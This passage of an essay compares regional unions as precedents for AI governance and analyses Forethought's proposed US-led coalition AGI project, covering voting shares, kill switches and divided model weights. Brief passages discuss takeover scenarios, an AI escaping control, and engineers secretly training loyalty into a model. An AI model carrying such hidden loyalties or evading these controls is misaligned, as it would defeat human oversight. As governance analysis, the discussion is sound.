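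The Andean Court has nevertheless been one of the busiest international courts. In *Islands of Effective International Adjudication* (2009), Laurence Helfer, Karen Alter and Florencia Guerzovich counted more than 1,400 rulings, of which over 90% concerned patents, trademarks and other intellectual property. National patent offices asked for the court's guidance and generally followed it. Hardly anyone brought cases in most other fields.

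### ASEAN

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), founded in 1967, has been given the least power of any of these unions but has still achieved a good deal. Its governments decide by consensus and promise not to interfere in each other's affairs, yet they have abolished almost all tariffs between them. They have had a procedure for binding rulings on economic disputes since 2004 but have never used it. Every member pays the same amount towards the secretariat in Jakarta, so the budget is limited to what Laos can afford, although Singapore could pay far more.

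Because ASEAN decides by consensus, it has little power over a member that behaves badly. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, the other governments agreed a peace plan with its leader, who ignored it. They barred him from summits but could do little else. Outside powers can also exploit the need for consensus. In 2012 Cambodia, a close partner of China, blocked a joint statement by ASEAN's foreign ministers because other members wanted it to mention their maritime disputes with China. It was the first time in 45 years that the ministers had failed to issue one. An AI union that required consensus would be open to the same tactic, since Washington or Beijing would need only one friendly member to stop a decision.

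ASEAN's AI policy follows the same pattern as the rest of its work. Its 2024 guide on AI governance and ethics is voluntary.

### The West Indies Federation

Ten British territories in the Caribbean formed a true federation in January 1958, with an elected parliament and a prime minister, Grantley Adams of Barbados. Britain wanted to prepare them for independence as one country. The territories shared a language, a legal system and a cricket team, and had never fought each other.

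The government of the West Indies Federation had very little money or power. It could not tax incomes for the first five years and relied on a levy of about 9 million West Indian dollars a year, or about three dollars per inhabitant. A customs union and free movement were left for later. The government ran a small regiment, supported the university and operated two ships that Canada had donated. The most powerful politicians, Norman Manley of Jamaica and Eric Williams of Trinidad, preferred to stay in charge of their own islands.

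Jamaica had more than half the population of the ten-member West Indies Federation but only 17 of the 45 seats in its lower house. When the federal prime minister, Grantley Adams, suggested that the federation might one day impose its own taxes retroactively, many Jamaicans concluded that they would have to pay for the smaller islands. Trinidad, which had oil, feared the arrival of poor migrants. Jamaica's premier, Norman Manley, held a referendum in September 1961, and 54% of voters chose to leave. Trinidad's premier, Eric Williams, remarked that "one from ten leaves nought" and took Trinidad out as well. Britain dissolved the federation in May 1962.

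Some of the smaller islands later succeeded by sharing fewer powers. They have a common supreme court and a common currency, which has had the same exchange rate with the US dollar since 1976 and has been run by a common central bank since 1983. None of them could have run a credible currency alone, and no member is large enough to feel that it is supporting all the others.

### Why the results differ

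Six or seven cases cannot settle why one union flourishes and another fails, but they can show which explanations have obvious exceptions.

Walter Mattli argued in *The Logic of Regional Integration* (1999) that a union needs companies that press for common rules because they would profit from a larger market, and a leading state willing to coordinate those rules and compensate those who lose. Germany has long paid more into the EU than it gets back, while Brazil, which is just as dominant in Mercosur, pays much less. Mercosur's fund for its poorer regions was designed to spend about $100 million a year, roughly 0.003% of the members' combined income. The EU spends about a hundred times that share on the same purpose. Jamaica was unwilling to pay for the West Indies Federation, and Kenya's East African partners thought it kept too much of the gain from their union. Mattli's theory fits most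 of these unions well, but this is only a weak test because he developed it partly from the European and Latin American record.

Only the United States could fully act as the leading state for frontier AI. It would have to share computing power with other members and accept rules that it could easily avoid by staying out. Without it, Germany or Japan could pay for poorer members' access to computers, but could not coordinate an industry based mostly in California. Demand from companies is also uncertain. AI developers may well prefer one safety test to thirty, but few will lobby for an authority that can stop their training runs.

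Trade dependence is a weaker explanation than the gap between the EU's 60% and other regions' figures suggests. The six founders of the European Economic Community sent only about a third of their exports to each other in the late 1950s, so integration itself produced much of the EU's internal trade. Trade dependence also doesn't explain the differences among regions outside Europe. ASEAN's members trade with each other most but have transferred the least power, and the Andean countries have the strongest court even though they trade with each other least.

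Dependence on outsiders seems to matter more, and an AI union would depend heavily on them. Suppose a member buys 90% of its AI services from American companies and 10% from fellow members. If the US government offered it better terms for ignoring the union's rules, the member would be risking only the 10% to improve its terms on the 90%. Venezuela left the Andean Community after its neighbours made separate deals with the United States.

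Another theory is that democracies make better partners because their courts are independent and their voters can punish a government that breaks its word. Edward Mansfield, Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff found in *Why Democracies Cooperate More* (2002) that democracies are more likely to conclude trade agreements. The EU's difficulties with Hungary also fit this theory. But Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru had military governments in 1979, when they and two other Andean countries signed the treaty creating their common court. All three had returned to civilian rule by the time the court began work. Democracy may therefore matter more for using common institutions than for founding them, since patent offices probably would not have followed the court's rulings so faithfully under military rule.

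If that is right, a world body for AI that included China should rely on evidence that other governments could check for themselves, such as sealed records from chips and data centres, rather than on national judges to enforce its decisions.

Regional unions also tend to be weak when their member governments lack administrative capacity. A government that struggles to collect its own customs duties will struggle to collect a levy for the African Union, and Popova's account of slow accessions rests on the same observation. Capacity is not enough, though, because Singapore has one of the most effective governments in the world and belongs to a union with very few powers. In AI, the scarce capacity is technical, since few governments employ people who can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Countries that lack such people could share a laboratory, as the eastern Caribbean islands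 share a central bank, which would give them a reason to join a body governing AI even if they owned no advanced chips.

### Governing an industry that is based elsewhere

In most of the unions compared here, members pooled control of things they owned, such as coal mines, railways or their own markets. But most members of an AI union would own no frontier compute. If each had an equal vote, they would mainly be voting on the property of one or two others. The largest owner would have most of the assets but a minority of the seats, as Jamaica did in the West Indies Federation, and could leave at any time, taking its data centres with it.

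The Andean experience with patents is the most encouraging precedent for countries in this position. The big drug companies were foreign, and no Andean state could tell them what to invent, but the members could jointly decide what patent protection to give in their own markets. In 2001, in a dispute over Viagra, the Andean court ruled that Peru had broken the common rules by granting patents on new uses of existing drugs. Peru's patent office stopped granting such patents, although the companies and the American government wanted them. Small countries could do the same for AI by agreeing on common conditions for selling models to hospitals, banks and public services, and having national regulators apply them.

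This would give them influence over what companies sell but not over what companies train, and they would have to be willing to do without a model that failed the test. Unlike refusing a patent, which keeps a medicine cheap, refusing a model could leave hospitals with worse software than their neighbours have. To keep refusing a model, a region would need at least two acceptable suppliers, so that no single company could wait for the most impatient member to give in.

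## A coalition project to build AGI that could become a world government

A group of governments that built AGI together might end up ruling the world without anyone having founded a world government. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society could handle very advanced AI, argued this in January 2026. It also designed a project, led by the United States with eight allies as partners, intended to keep such a government from becoming a dictatorship. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) describe the argument as work in progress and their recommendations as "weakly held".

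### How a laboratory could become a government

The argument has five steps:

1. Researchers learn to make an AGI reliably pursue the aims they give it, which is known as alignment.
2. The project's governing board chooses those aims and has the final say whenever they are unclear or need changing.
3. The AGI speeds up AI research so much that it soon leads to superintelligence, a process known as an intelligence explosion.
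4. Superintelligence gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, which means a large enough lead in technology and other resources to dominate the world completely.
5. Nobody outside the project stops it in time.

The board would then decide what happened to everyone else. In Forethought's speculative scenario, the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, build its own army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. It could also give power back, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

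If alignment fails, the danger is an AI that nobody controls. Even if it succeeds, the board might have only formal authority, because the engineers who train the model, or the officials who supervise them, could secretly make it loyal to themselves.

The speed of the intelligence explosion is also very uncertain. Suppose the project is four months ahead, close to Epoch AI's estimate of the usual lead, when its AI starts making research ten times faster. It would make forty months of ordinary progress in the four months before its nearest rival sped up too. A lead that hardly matters today could therefore become very large, unless the rival stole the model first or research slowed down for lack of chips to test ideas on.

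A project that led in AI research would still have to turn that lead into physical power. Factories, robots and power stations take time to build, and disarming a nuclear power would mean finding submarines designed to stay hidden. Other governments could use that time to respond. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that nobody knows how fast, lasting and concentrated an intelligence explosion would be, and argue only that the evidence does not rule out an extreme one. Their argument is a good reason to prepare for a project that gains overwhelming power, but it only weakly supports assuming that the first project will do so.

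Whether outsiders could stop the project depends partly on who runs it. A company is the easiest to stop, because its own government can watch it and take it over. Foreign governments might restrain a single country's project by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment. A coalition that included the chip suppliers would be the hardest to restrain. That makes a coalition the kind of project most likely to become a world government, but MacAskill and Hadshar recommend one because they think it is much less likely than a single government or company to become a dictatorship.

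### Why they want a coalition of democracies

A company's AGI might answer to its chief executive, or to a board that the chief executive could outwit. MacAskill and Hadshar prefer governments because democracies have long experience of controlling political power. A reader of the forum version replied that democracies have never faced a situation where officials could seize so much power so quickly. This is a strong objection to a project run by one government, and a coalition would only partly address it.

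The proposal would limit control to democracies, mainly because the United States would refuse to give up as much power as a global democracy required. Public opinion may be less of an obstacle. For *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries. A majority across the countries rejected a world government only when the question didn't specify its form and the researchers weighted countries equally. But people who like the idea in a survey may not support a treaty that puts their country in a minority.

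MacAskill and Hadshar also suggest that global democracy could increase the risk of authoritarianism. They report that 64% of people in a survey of 24 countries said rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the eight countries they consider most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31%.

The source appears to be Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which gives a median of 31% across 24 countries, with countries ranging from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. The 64% is probably an average weighted by population, whereas a median counts every country equally. India has about two fifths of the people in the 24 countries, so it alone would contribute about 35 of the 64 points.

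The survey is weak evidence about how a world democracy would behave. Many people who told Pew that rule by a strong leader would be good may not want to abolish elections. When Pew asked what would improve democracy, no more than 1% in any country proposed replacing it with a nondemocratic system. Support for autocracy is also a concern in some of the coalition's likely members. VOA reports that 26% of Americans supported rule by a strong leader, and The Independent reports that support for autocracy had risen in Germany and South Korea.

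MacAskill and Hadshar also argue from the number of people represented. Going from one ruler to a hundred million voters increases that number by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion people adds only about one more. They conclude that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding autocracy rather than from including everybody.

Counting people in orders of magnitude makes the step from one ruler to a hundred people as important as the step from 80 million to 8 billion. This is defensible if the aim is to hear a variety of moral views, since the millionth person from the same country seldom adds a new one. But the nine countries Forethought proposes as founders have about 760 million people, or 9% of humanity, and they are far from a random sample. None is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and none has a Muslim majority. Admitting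 India or Nigeria would add many views the founders lack.

### What the real Intelsat did

Forethought models its proposed project on the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone, because its technology was far ahead of Europe's and the American company that managed the system raised $200 million from investors. But the US government wanted to beat the Soviet Union in the contest for influence in poor countries, and to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a system that served only rich countries.

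The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement on Intelsat in August 1964, two years after Congress had authorised the project. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. For 14 types of important decision, it also needed the support of partners holding another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together held only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. On some matters, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block these decisions indefinitely.

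Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The members then negotiated a permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American share of the votes at 40%. The Soviet Union's rival network remained small. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competition from other satellites and undersea cables had made a common system less necessary.

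The Intelsat precedent shows that the United States will sometimes share a strategic technology that it could develop alone. But both sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could accept a poor deal at first and count on a better one later. If an AGI project made the United States stronger every month, its allies would have less bargaining power when the terms were renegotiated. Forethought acknowledges this difference. Intelsat's manager also could not have used satellites to overpower the organization's members.

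### "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the Five Eyes, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, in the hope of making it easier for China to join later.

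Members would need the organisation's permission for any training run above 10<sup>27</sup> calculations, ten times the usual threshold for reporting. The organisation would hire one or more AI companies and pay for runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Forethought expects this to make AGI arrive sooner, but thinks the resulting lead would let the project slow down at the most dangerous moments. Slowing down might be hard if the project's large training runs had frightened other countries into racing.

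The founders would invest in proportion to their equity, and countries would vote in proportion to it too:

| Who holds the equity | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The draft treaty requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions, which include hiring the company, limiting what the AI's constitution may contain, deploying a model, releasing its weights, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty.

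How much this limits the United States depends on who else can vote. The next table counts only the equity of countries entitled to vote:

| Countries with votes | Voting equity | American share of the votes | Can the US pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67% | 77.6% | Yes |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77% | 67.5% | Yes, narrowly |
| Founders and countries that have bought the whole 23% | 90% | 57.8% | No |
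| All of these | 100% | 52% | No |

If the countries in good standing have no votes, the United States keeps two thirds of the votes, and can amend the treaty by itself, until other countries have bought 11 of the 23 points for sale. This might never happen if companies bought most of them. If the two thirds instead referred to all equity, including shares without votes, the United States would at first need almost all of the nine founders to agree, because they have 67% between them.

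Major decisions would also need the consent of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, according to Forethought's summary of the plan, but the draft treaty omits this condition. The United States would have to persuade five allies, and any four could block a decision. This would be the main check on American power, so it belongs in the treaty.

Even then, the draft's list of major decisions includes adopting a safety policy for AI development, which would take a two-thirds vote, but does not include approving each training run. If the policy allowed a run that the eight allies considered reckless, the United States could go ahead with it by simple majority.

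MacAskill and Hadshar use a simplified model to show why sharing control among several governments helps. They assume a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy has authoritarian aims. If four such leaders would have to cooperate to take over the project, the chance is 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16%. Under Forethought's rules, the American president can make ordinary decisions alone, so the chance for those decisions stays at 20%. A major decision would require the president and at least five of the eight other leaders, and the chance that all of them have authoritarian aims is about 0.2%.

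That figure is correct only if leaders turn authoritarian independently of one another, but a war or a depression could bring similar people to power in several countries at once. The United States could also pressure allies that rely on it for defence. The risk also grows with time. With the same 20% chance for each president, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five successive presidents has authoritarian aims. For a body that might last for centuries, limits on what one government can do alone matter much more than the character of its first leaders.

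### Kill switches and divided weights

Forethought would place half the project's compute in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The plan leaves open whether one leader could use them alone. If one could, New Zealand, with about 5 million people, could halt the project, and so could anyone who hacked its government. If all nine had to agree, the switches would be useless against the United States, which could refuse. The compute authority's off-switches, which about 30% of members could trigger together, are a sensible compromise.

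The project would also encrypt the model weights, divide them among the founders and decrypt them only if two thirds of the founders agreed. Adi Shamir published a method for this kind of secret sharing in 1979. Suppose the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. A person who knows one other point on the line learns nothing about that height, but two people who combine their points can draw the line and find the height. With a more complicated curve, nine people can each hold a point, and any six of them, but no fewer, can recover the secret.

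This would protect weights in storage, but a data centre has to decrypt them to run the model, and half of the computers would be in the United States. Special chips can keep the weights encrypted everywhere outside the processor, but a government that controlled the building and had skilled engineers might eventually break that protection. The switches and the encryption would be most useful for stopping a seizure early. Once the United States had a working copy of a superintelligence and enough other chips to run it, its allies could no longer shut it down.

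### The older argument about world government

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), he explained that it could be a democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could prevent wars and arms races, but if it went bad, so would the whole of civilisation.

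Jebari and Adler (2025) argue in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that unity would reduce the risk of extinction by preventing wars between great powers and the careless development of weapons and AI. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of human extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If the risk stayed the same each century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of surviving for a thousand years.

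If a world government halved the risk, a figure invented for illustration, humanity's chance of survival would rise to about 42%. If a third of such governments became permanent tyrannies, the chance of surviving in freedom would be 28%, still better than the 16% in a divided world. If two thirds did, it would be only 14%. This comparison treats permanent tyranny as no better than extinction and assumes that a divided world would avoid it. On those assumptions, a world government is worth the risk unless its chance of becoming a permanent tyranny exceeds about 60%.

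Kant's fear of a despotic world state rested partly on economics. Fang explains in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* that Kant expected competition between states to restrain their rulers. A ruler who wants a strong army needs wealth, and so must leave people enough freedom to create it. A world state would have no rivals, so it would lack this reason to tolerate freedom. Its decisions would also seem too remote for most citizens to follow closely, which would weaken public criticism. Some scholars, including Pauline Kleingeld, read Kant as objecting only to a world state created by force.

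The economic argument has exceptions, such as North Korea, which has had a richer and freer rival next door for decades. AI could make Kant's problem worse, because rulers whose wealth came from machines would need free citizens less, even if they had foreign rivals.

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that new leaders had often loosened totalitarian systems after an old leader died, and that contact with richer, freer countries had destroyed people's faith in those systems. A world government would leave no freer countries to compare it with. AI might also remove the problem of succession, if a ruler could leave behind a system that kept carrying out his wishes. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand.

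Other writers doubt that a world government will ever exist. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that states will not submit peacefully to a common authority and that oceans make conquering the world too difficult. In *A World Government*, Yacoub (2018) considers one unfeasible as long as peoples have a right to self-determination. Forethought's scenario avoids most of these objections, because a project with superintelligence would not need the consent of the countries it came to dominate.

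Alexander Wendt thinks a world state is inevitable, and guesses that it will take about 200 years. In his theory, people and nations struggle to be recognised as equals. Unequal arrangements break down because it is hard to keep people in an inferior position, so only a state that guarantees equal recognition to everyone can last. By this reasoning, a world run by nine founders would be unstable. But if AI made surveillance and repression much easier, an unequal order might last much longer than Wendt expects.

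World federalists answer the fear of tyranny by arguing that a federal government can be limited to a few powers. The United World Federalists, founded in 1947, wanted a transformed United Nations to control armaments. National governments would have kept their schools, police and courts, so a dictator who captured the centre would not have controlled everyday life. This is a good answer for a body that controls only weapons, but if the body controlled superintelligence, the system it used for defence could also take over the schools, police and courts.

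Daniel Deudney, another political scientist, has an idea that fits AI better. He opposes giving a world state control of the most destructive weapons and would instead require several separate authorities to agree before they could be used. Forethought's kill switches and divided weights apply a similar principle to AI. They divide control of the AI itself, which is safer than giving one body full control and trusting it to stay within its powers.

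### Exit, elections and courts

Members of ordinary unions have ways to resist a centre that abuses its power. They can leave, as Britain left the EU. Voters can remove the governments that support the abuse, and people can challenge it in court.

Most members of an AGI project would gain little by leaving. A founder that left would take its data centres but have only a fragment of the encrypted weights, and the project might no longer need that founder's chip factories. The United States, however, could leave with half the compute. The draft treaty contains no rules for withdrawal, so it does not settle who would keep what.

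Citizens would not vote for the project's board, so elections would give them only indirect influence over it. American voters would have by far the most influence, through their choice of president. Elections also depend on officials and soldiers who refuse to help a president stay in office illegally. *Liberty by Design*, a web book on AI and political freedom, argues that automation will make it much easier to seize power. If machines could do the work of soldiers and civil servants, a president would need fewer people to cooperate.

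Courts have the same weakness, because judges rely on others to enforce their rulings. Forethought's draft leaves enforcement to a vote of the members and creates no court, so a member with two thirds of the votes would decide whether to punish itself.

The AI itself might be a more effective safeguard. Forethought wants the AI's constitution to prevent it from being loyal to any single person or country. An AI that refused illegal orders could provide the check that soldiers provided in the past by disobeying. But the founders would have to be sure that nobody had trained a secret loyalty into it, and that a simple majority could not order a new model trained without this rule. Each founder should therefore have its own inspectors at every training run, with a right to see the data and test the finished model.

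MacAskill and Hadshar want the first arrangement to be temporary, because people could design a better one later with advice from advanced AI. The draft treaty calls for a permanent agreement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If the members failed to agree, the interim rules might continue, and the United States would have little reason to compromise. A rule that froze new training runs until the members agreed would give every government a reason to negotiate a permanent agreement.

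The proposal would also fix each country's share of the votes, so that no country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital people. But fixed shares could become very unfair as real populations changed, which is another reason to renegotiate them.

A companion proposal in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) would start the wider negotiations at a dangerous moment, once AI had passed certain thresholds. The United States would pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties. By comparison, Intelsat's members needed more than two years to agree on the text of their permanent treaty. AI advisers might speed up the drafting, but governments would still have to decide what they could accept.

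### Why the United States might join

Sharing the cost is a weak reason for the United States to join. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The other founders would cover 15% of that, saving the United States about $150 billion. That is less than a quarter of what the biggest American technology companies are spending on computing clusters in 2026.

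The allies have more to offer in chips and researchers. They could guarantee the project first claim on new chip-making equipment and keep that equipment from rivals, and talented researchers might prefer a joint project to one that gave a single country control of the world. The allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines or ban American AI from their markets. Forethought admits that such threats seem unlikely today. The threats would also become less effective as American companies stockpiled chips, so the allies would have to bargain well before AGI arrived.

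Whether the United States would join such a project depends heavily on how important its leaders expect AI to be. If they expect it to be about as important as electricity, they have little reason to give foreign governments a kill switch. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they may fear both losing control of it and provoking a war, and those fears could justify a large concession. But the same belief would also make building AGI alone more tempting. Forethought thinks a joint project is more likely if leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they probably won't expect one.

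The strongest argument for joining is that it would protect Americans from their own government. A president who needed five foreign leaders' consent to change the AI's constitution could not easily turn the AI against domestic opponents. Congress might value that protection more than the president would.

### China and the countries left out

China could buy shares and join, but it would have little power. Even if it bought the whole 23% and no other newcomers had votes, it would hold only about 26% of the votes. The founders would hold the other 74%, enough to pass any major decision without China. The treaty would also invite Taiwan to join, under the name Chinese Taipei.

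If China stayed out, it would have to stop training frontier models without the organisation's permission or lose all AI-related trade with the members. In return, countries in good standing would receive cheap access to approved models, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would divide 10% of the equity, half equally and half by population. China would get about 0.9% of the total equity. If AGI earned $10 trillion a year in profit, China would receive about $90 billion, or $64 per person.

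Poor countries without AI companies might welcome such an offer. A great power would find it much less attractive, because the body making the promise about sovereignty could soon break it without consequences. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), called this a commitment problem. A state that expects to become much weaker may fight now, even if its rival sincerely promises restraint, because nothing will hold the rival to its promise later.

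MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that excluded countries might steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up or attack the data centres. They recommend generous benefits and "credible reassurances", but are reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power. A similar problem arose after 1949, when Clarence Streit's Atlantic Union Committee proposed a federal union of democracies that could grow into a free world government. Soviet leaders condemned it as an attempt to strengthen the bloc against them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Chinese leaders would have more reason to suspect the same of a union that was also building superintelligence.

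Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes that the United States and China agree from the start on a superintelligence with a narrow job. It would stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism, prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, and leave other matters to governments. Both countries would inspect its training. The major powers could amend its duties or retire it only by consensus. The rules would not name these powers, in case today's major powers became unimportant.

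Neyman's plan treats China more equally than Forethought's does and therefore gives it less reason to attack. It also requires more of the technology, because two rivals would have to trust a machine strong enough to defeat them both, and Neyman assumes that researchers have essentially solved alignment. The two countries would have to agree in advance on what the machine should do about Taiwan, and he accepts that China might join only if an exception allowed it to invade. If they could not trust one system, he suggests that each might build its own and use it to monitor the other side.

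Forethought could borrow part of this without giving China a vote on what the AI should do. China could have inspectors at the training runs and shared control of the kill switches, so that it could help stop the project. It might abuse that power to delay a project it disliked, and the United States would find the arrangement very hard to accept. But giving China a promise it could enforce would do more to prevent a war than giving it a larger share of the profits.
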